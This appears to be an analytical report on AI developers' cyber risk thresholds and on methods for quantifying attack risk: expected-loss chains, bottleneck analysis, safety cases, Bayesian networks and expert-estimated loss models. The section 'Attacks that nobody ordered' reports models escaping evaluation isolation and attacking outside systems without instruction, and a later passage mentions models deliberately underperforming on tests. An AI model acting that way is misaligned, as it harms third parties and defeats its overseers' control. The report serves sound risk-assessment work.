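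Part of the objection is also out of date. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues described multi-stage attack planning as still at an early stage. By September, Astra had solved nine of the ten multi-stage scenarios in Irregular's test. No developer has shown a model taking over a hardened company network from start to finish, but that now looks much more likely than it did.

The developers' best answer is that the frameworks are meant for extreme harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes them as addressing "high-severity or extreme risks". If helping with a phishing email were enough to reach a threshold, every capable language model would reach it, and the threshold would no longer distinguish Astra from models that merely write well. Companies have other ways to deal with everyday misuse. Anthropic banned the accounts described in its reports, improved its filters and shared information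 with the authorities, all without needing a threshold determination.

Developers also need thresholds for attacks that have not yet happened. Attackers in the 2026 cyber cases used models weaker than the best ones available, so the record only shows what people could do with older technology. A company that waited for a recorded attack before setting a threshold would learn about the danger only after people had been harmed.

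These are good arguments for a high standard of harm, but weaker ones for requiring a new vulnerability or a hardened target, because familiar methods can also do enormous damage. The forum cites NotPetya as a precedent for a catastrophic cyberattack. That malware spread around the world in June 2017, partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March and partly with stolen passwords. Among the 2026 cases, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, and claimed they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

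Full automation is not a reliable sign of severity. Anthropic notes that autonomy makes operations faster and larger, but that a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases. A developer whose threshold requires the model to work alone could overlook those cases.

Attacks that are unremarkable individually can also add up to extreme harm. If all 17 victims of the 2025 campaign had received and paid the largest demand, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Ten criminals working at that pace for a year would collect more than $1 billion. The actual total would be lower because most victims would receive smaller demands or refuse to pay. California's definition also counts only single incidents, so it would not cover the combined harm.

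A developer could therefore set a high damage threshold without specifying the attack method. Google and G42 come closest to doing this. Their thresholds have the lowest scores in the table of threat models, but either one would cover a catastrophe that began with a stolen password. The thresholds would be much more useful if the companies specified the scenarios and the amount of damage they have in mind.

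### Attacks that nobody ordered

Most threat models begin with a person who wants to do harm. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Britain's AI Security Institute reported unrequested attacks on outsiders in one of its own tests that month.

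The Frontier Model Forum notes that only some frameworks distinguish deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards. The wording of the cyber thresholds differs in a similar way. Microsoft, Amazon and Google refer to uplift, and Magic refers to malicious actors. These thresholds don't naturally apply when a model attacks on its own initiative, because it has no attacker to help, though the companies may cover this elsewhere in their policies. OpenAI, Meta, G42 and Anthropic's version 2.2 describe abilities that would be dangerous whether a person or the model started the attack.

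Even these broader thresholds measure only what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Suppose two models find and exploit flaws equally well, but one attacks outsiders in one test out of 100 and the other never does. Both would be on the same side of every cyber threshold, so a developer couldn't use the thresholds to determine which is safer to leave running unattended. A capability threshold can still help, because a model that can't break into a well-defended system is much less dangerous when it misbehaves.

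The most relevant provision was in OpenAI's framework, which required safeguards against harmful behaviour by a High model before large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had welcomed the prominence of this risk in 2025, but called the suggested safeguards "quite concerning/inadequate". The July incident happened during testing, which the requirement didn't clearly cover. OpenAI said in August that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had left out some other runs in which models used tools.

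Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the models were more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been in those products. This is partly because testers have to remove a model's refusals and push it to hack as well as it can to find out whether it has reached a threshold. A framework that requires safeguards only after a model is found to have reached one therefore leaves testing, the riskiest stage, unprotected.

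In August, OpenAI began to require monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. These rules address the July incident more directly than any published cyber threshold does.

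California's law fits this kind of attack better than it fits crime, because its cyber clause requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. In Anthropic's cases, people generally chose the targets and reviewed the results. The July models chose a target that nobody had given them, though the harm was far too small to meet the law's definition.

A developer could also set a limit on how often a model attacks without permission. OpenAI's honeypot tests, in which Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, provide some initial evidence, but showing that such attempts are rare enough would take a very large number of tests. If a model made no attempt in 300 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that ran 100,000 such tasks would see about 1,000 attempts. Ordinary work should probably lead to fewer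 attempts than honeypots do, but a single successful attack on an outside company would be enough to cause another incident.

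## Methods for tying a threshold to attack steps and expected harm

Most published thresholds don't specify the attacker or give a figure for how much damage is too much. Researchers have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. A developer can measure which steps of real attacks cost attackers the most, write out the argument from a test result to a conclusion about risk, connect its evidence in a network of probabilities, or estimate yearly losses in dollars. All these methods begin by dividing an attack into steps.

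### Expected loss from a chain of steps

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to extort engineering firms, and each success does $10 million of damage. To succeed, they have to get into the network, reach the file server and copy out the drawings before anyone stops them. They manage the first step 30% of the time, the second 20% of the time once they are in, and the third 50% of the time after that. The expected loss per year is

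attempts × P(step 1) × P(step 2) × P(step 3) × damage = 100 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $10 million = $30 million.

Now suppose a new model helps with the first two steps, and later attracts more criminals.

| Situation | Attempts | Probability of each step | Successes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 3 | $30 million |
| The model helps with two steps | 100 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 10 | $100 million |
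| The number of attempts also doubles | 200 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 20 | $200 million |

The model adds 20 percentage points to the probability of success at each of two steps, but the number of successes more than triples because the probabilities multiply. The weakest step has the most room to improve, so making the second step certain would multiply the original loss by five, while making the third step certain would only double it.

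The five inputs to such a calculation are hard to find, but a developer that had them could set its threshold at, for example, an added loss of $50 million a year. Outsiders could then dispute any of the inputs.

### Finding the costly steps

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe a method developed at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could greatly reduce the time, money and skill needed for demanding stages of an attack. They compare their approach to measuring inflation, in which statisticians track the price of a basket of goods. Their basket contains types of attack, and they track what an attacker needs to carry them out instead of prices.

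To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks across more than 20 countries, along with Google's records of security breaches. They chose seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which means flooding a service with traffic until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which secretly intercept a connection
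- SQL injection
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

Bottleneck analysis comes next. Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as any stage that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take to repeat 13 damaging attacks since 2010, including NotPetya and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They assumed that a Google specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers priced that specialist's time at $500,000 a year.

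| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Builds the exploit or malware | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals the data or does the damage | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | Uses the vulnerability | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | Gets the exploit or malware to the target | 4 | 8% |
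| Command and control | Directs the hacked machines from outside | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | Makes the access last | 2 | 3% |

A developer could use these shares to decide which skills to test first. In an attack with average shares, a model that halved the cost of weaponisation would cut the total cost by 18%, while one that halved the cost of installation would cut it by less than 2%. The shares also show how demanding a cost threshold can be. Even if a model made weaponisation and reconnaissance free, the attack would still cost almost half as much as before, whereas Magic's threshold is a tenfold reduction.

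In the third stage, the researchers test a model on the bottlenecks. They gave 50 unpublished hacking challenges from the testing company Pattern Labs to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue 30 commands per challenge. The model solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks that involved avoiding detection or adapting to defences, 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often mistyped commands or kept trying minor variations of a generic approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Much stronger models have since appeared.

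Finally, the method combines the savings at each stage into a "cost differential score" for the model. The published results include success rates and a heat map of potential savings, but not this score or an estimate of how many days or dollars an attacker would save. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much of the 36% for weaponisation a model removes when it solves 30% of malware tasks.

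The cost estimates have weaknesses too. SolarWinds alone raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. All 13 attacks were exceptionally damaging, so the sample may not represent the ordinary intrusions in the attack record. A novice would also struggle with different steps than a Google specialist would. The five criminals in the earlier threat model might be unable to turn a published flaw into an exploit at any price they could pay.

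Even so, the method corrects a bias in testing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluators focused heavily on vulnerability exploitation and paid too little attention to reconnaissance, evasion and staying inside a network. Anthropic's later data on banned accounts, most of which used AI to hide files or weaken defences, suggests they were right.

### Writing out the argument

When a developer decides that a model is below a threshold, its reasoning from test scores to safety is often implicit. A safety case makes that reasoning explicit and supports each step with evidence. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft already write safety cases. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could write one for a model's hacking abilities. Four of the seven researchers worked at what is now Britain's AI Security Institute.

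Their template argues that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk, even without safeguards. It has four levels:

1. **Claim.** The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
2. **Risk models.** The developer identifies the easiest ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm, each with an attacker, a route and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical non-expert attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of skill.
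3. **Proxy tasks.** The developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as CTF challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It uses expert opinion or trials with people to show that the tasks are good substitutes.
4. **Evidence.** The developer tests the model alone, with human oversight or in trials with novices. The results must show that the non-expert still does worse than an apprentice.

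Each move from one level to the next relies on an assumption, which the developer must write down and defend. The second level depends on the list of risk models being complete, and the third depends on success in an exercise resembling success in a real attack. The developer also lists "defeaters", or reasons the argument could fail. An obvious one would be that the model deliberately underperforms.

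The template concentrates on the easiest attacks because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This shortcut is reasonable if a model's skills improve together, but they may not. Astra can build an exploit for a hardened browser, yet it failed about half of Irregular's evasion tasks. A model with such uneven skills might fail an easy scenario that requires stealth but succeed in a harder one that doesn't.

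A developer cannot test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For these attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and evidence that the developer can respond quickly. They point out that a developer cannot effectively take an open model offline, so making its safety case requires more foresight.

The template sets no numerical limit on risk. Goemans and colleagues consider a qualitative limit the "most intellectually honest" choice, because giving a number would imply rigour that the field doesn't yet have. A safety case can therefore make the path from threat to test explicit while leaving "unacceptable" as vague as it is in the developers' own thresholds.

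This version of the argument also stops working once a model is capable enough to cause the harm. OpenAI could not use it for Astra or GPT-6 Cyber, both of which it rated Critical. It would instead have to argue that its safeguards prevent the harm, or that the models would behave well despite being able to cause it. Those arguments need evidence about jailbreaks, monitoring and the models' behaviour, which is harder to obtain than evidence that a model failed a test.

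### Connecting evidence in a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to combine test scores, incident reports and expert opinion. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. Each variable, or node, has a set of possible states. For instance, the quality of a phishing email might be poor, good or expert. An arrow, or edge, from one node to another means the first affects the second.

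To build a network for a threshold, a developer would break the threshold into variables, decide which ones influence which, and estimate the probabilities. The developer gives each node with no arrows leading into it a starting probability, called a prior. Every other node needs a set of probabilities for each combination of the states that influence it. The work grows quickly, since a node with three influences, each with four possible states, needs 64 sets of probabilities.

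The network updates its estimates when new evidence arrives. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model can help criminals as much as the model in the expected-loss example. It has a test that such a model would pass 80% of the time and a weaker model 10% of the time. If the model passes, then

P(capable | pass) = (0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.67.

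The developer can use this result to calculate the expected loss, which is $100 million if the model is capable and $30 million if it isn't.

| Evidence | Probability that the model is capable | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | $44 million |
| The model passes | 67% | $77 million |
| The model fails | 5% | $34 million |

Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise the probability to 94%. But two tests that draw on the same published exploits are not independent, because a model that has memorized the answers would pass both.

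Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small set of observations, whose number reflects the expert's confidence. For example, an expert might think that 20% of employees will click on a certain kind of email. If the developer gives this opinion the weight of ten observations, it counts as two clicks in ten. If 12 of 30 employees then click in a trial, the new estimate is (2 + 12) ÷ (10 + 30), or 35%. The expert's opinion matters less as more data arrives.

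#### The phishing example

Jackson and colleagues apply the idea to phishing. Their diagram includes nodes for the model's command of language and the company's email filters, and it ends with the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. They also gather evidence that could supply numbers for the diagram. They cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written automatically, about the same as for messages by human experts, while 12% clicked on links in ordinary phishing messages. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

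If those rates applied at one company, 1,000 ordinary messages would lead to 120 clicks and 1,000 AI-written ones to 540. With the AI filter, about 27 of the AI-written messages would get through and lead to about 15 clicks. In this calculation, the filter therefore affects the number of clicks more than the quality of the writing does. Real attackers would adapt their messages to get past the filter, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show why a network needs nodes for defence.

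Jackson and colleagues call their network illustrative and don't use it to estimate the probability that any model has crossed a threshold. They acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities. Their proposal therefore shows what evidence a developer would need and how to combine it, but it hasn't yet shown that the resulting estimate would be reliable.

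They sensibly suggest testing a network by giving it only the data from before a known campaign, such as GTG-1002, and checking whether it would have predicted the campaign.

### Nine models of yearly losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete attempt to quantify these risks. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the work. The paper presents nine risk models, each for a particular attacker, target and method, and grades attackers from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

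| Attacker's level | Attack | Expected yearly loss with the best AI of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Rose, by the largest factor |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Rose |
| 2 | Theft of passwords for sale to other criminals | Rose |
| 3 | Denial of service | Rose |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rose |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Fell |
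| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Rose |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Rose |
| 5 | Espionage | Fell |

Each model multiplies the four factors introduced earlier: attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per success. To get the probability of success, the researchers went through the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, such as initial access and lateral movement, and kept those that an attacker must complete in the scenario. An attack succeeds only if every tactic does, so

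P(success) = P(tactic 1) × P(tactic 2, given tactic 1) × … × P(last tactic, given the one before).

They first estimated these values for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, using incident data from roughly the previous two or three years and a specialist's review.

The researchers then linked the values to two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 CTF tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each value would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain level. The experts' answers connect a benchmark score to a set of probabilities and then to a loss in dollars, a connection that most thresholds lack.

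#### Where the numbers came from

Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware against a small company. They first worked separately, then discussed their reasons and revised their answers. The model had ten values to estimate at each of five levels of difficulty, so a full set was 50 estimates per person, each with a range and an explanation. The researchers had approached 43 people to find these nine.

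For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values, to get a distribution of losses instead of a single figure.

For the scenario that both groups estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

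The two scenarios in which estimated losses fell also show how such estimates can go wrong. Claude's explanations mentioned "operational friction", the plausible idea that an unreliable tool could mislead a skilled attacker. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. Claude often gave narrower ranges than the baseline did and left out rare, very large values. Suppose a ransom is $1 million 95% of the time and $20 million 5% of the time, an average of $1.95 million. If an estimator leaves out the large ransoms, the average falls to $1 million, and AI appears to have almost halved the damage even though nothing has changed.

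The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but the broader findings may be more reliable. Estimated losses rose further when they assumed a model that could solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor drove the increase across all nine scenarios, and AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones. This counts against thresholds that mention only novices or only automation.

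However, the results assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model and that defenders don't react. If companies in the invented example responded to the new model by halving the success rate of the third step, the expected loss would be $50 million instead of $100 million. Murray and colleagues accept this limitation and expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

### Probabilities and cut-offs

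Jackson and colleagues object that current thresholds are deterministic. A developer treats a model as risky if it exceeds a set level of capability and as safe otherwise, even though the evidence is uncertain and risk increases gradually. If the cut-off on a test were 60%, a model scoring 61% would need strong safeguards and one scoring 59% might need none, although repeating the test could reverse their order.

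A probabilistic threshold would account for that uncertainty. A developer could add monitoring when the probability that a model is capable reaches 10%, restrict access at 30% and halt development at 60%. In the invented example, the initial probability of 20% would trigger monitoring, and the 67% probability after the model passed the test would trigger a halt.

Probabilities let a developer respond in stages and explain how new evidence changed its decision, but the developer still has to decide where to set the cut-offs.

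xAI's definition of a catastrophe, as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, is only part of a risk threshold, because it gives the size of the harm but not an acceptable likelihood. A 0.1% chance per year of losing exactly $1 billion is an expected loss of $1 million, while a 10% chance is an expected loss of $100 million. xAI's definition fits both. To complete it, the company would have to state the highest probability it would accept and explain how a model's abilities affect that probability.

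An expected loss can obscure the size of the worst case. Three $10 million thefts a year and a 1% yearly chance of a $3 billion disaster both have an expected loss of $30 million a year. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage will exceed a certain amount. That seems the better measure for frameworks meant to prevent extreme harm.

### Objections to putting numbers on risk

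The basic problem is a shortage of data. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations. This makes the success rate of a single step especially hard to estimate, since the calculation has to include failed attempts. Jackson and colleagues add that the security industry may exaggerate threats in its reports to increase demand for its products.

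They nevertheless think cyber risk is a good place to start, because companies and governments have invested heavily in collecting incident data. They also point to shipping and the chemical industry, where researchers have used Bayesian networks to study rare accidents. Those researchers did not face an adversary who changes tactics in response to defences, which limits the comparison.

Experts can fill some of the gaps, but they disagree, and some make mistakes. In Murray and colleagues' study, one of the nine human experts estimated a value for an AI-assisted attack at about a third of the value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as people who recognise their own uncertainty should. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts adjusted their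 ranges well and others hardly did.

Small errors can also compound into a very large one. If all five inputs in the invented example were too low by a factor of 1.5, the true expected loss would be about $228 million instead of $30 million. If they were all too high by the same factor, it would be about $4 million. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but errors from the same source or the same optimistic assumption would not. A developer that reported "$30 million" without a range would imply more precision than the estimate has.

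Murray and colleagues reply that numbers make disagreements easier to locate. Two people who disagree about whether a model provides "meaningful" uplift may not know why. If one puts the chance of lateral movement at 20% and the other at 40%, they know what to test next. This is a good argument for publishing the inputs, even if readers don't trust the total.

The risk models also need updating. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to encrypt victims' files as well as steal them but now increasingly just steals them. After such a change, a researcher may have to remove a step from the risk model as well as revise its probabilities. A benchmark that the best AI models have saturated also needs replacing, and experts would have to make new estimates for its successor. Each expert makes dozens of estimates for a single scenario, so a developer that releases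 a model every few months might struggle to keep up.

Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable even if the estimate were perfect. People whose hospital or power supply might be attacked have not agreed to the risk and have little influence over a developer's decisions. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, have to meet stricter limits for risks to schools, hospitals and prisons. A regulator can use statistics to work out what such a rule would cost, but not to decide whether hospitals deserve the extra protection.

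### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

These objections help explain why developers have kept capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum considers easier to test than risk. A developer under pressure to release a model could also adjust an assumption about criminals' plans more easily than it could explain away a working exploit.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a combined approach, which keeps this advantage and uses a limit on risk to help set the capability thresholds. A risk model identifies the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit. American nuclear regulators similarly use limits on risk to determine which safety measures are adequate.

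Suppose a regulator decides that the yearly loss in the invented example must not exceed $60 million. With 100 attempts, a 50% success rate at the third step and $10 million of damage per success, the limit is

P(step 1) × P(step 2) = 60 ÷ (100 × 0.5 × 10) = 0.12.

If a model helps only with the first step, getting in, and the second step's success rate stays at 20%, the first step's success rate can rise to 60% before losses reach the limit. If the model also raises the second step's rate to 40%, the first step's rate must stay at 30%, its level without the model. Separate cut-offs for each skill would not account for this combined effect, so the developer needs a threshold for the combination and tests that show how a score relates to each probability.

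Capability tests also cannot detect an increase in the number of criminals using the model. If the model attracted twice as many criminals without making any of them more successful, the expected loss would still double from $30 million to the $60 million limit. The developer would have to monitor how people use the model after release and revise the threshold if the number of attempts grew.

Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform a company's capability thresholds and release decisions without mechanically determining them, and should have a larger role if they become more reliable. A company could allow for error by lowering the limit on the combination, for instance from 0.12 to 0.08. It could also use two limits, as Britain's nuclear regulator does. The regulator's upper limit for the yearly risk of death is one in 10,000, and it considers a risk below one in a million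 "broadly acceptable". A developer could halt above its upper limit, release below its lower one, and add safeguards in between.

Developers have adopted parts of these methods. Google DeepMind's researchers devised the bottleneck analysis and connected it to the safeguards in the company's framework, although version 3.0 of that framework still gives no figure for severe harm. OpenAI has introduced safety cases. Regulators do not require developers to trace the full chain from attack steps to losses. A developer could apparently satisfy both California's law and the European code of practice with a well-documented test score, without estimating expected harm.
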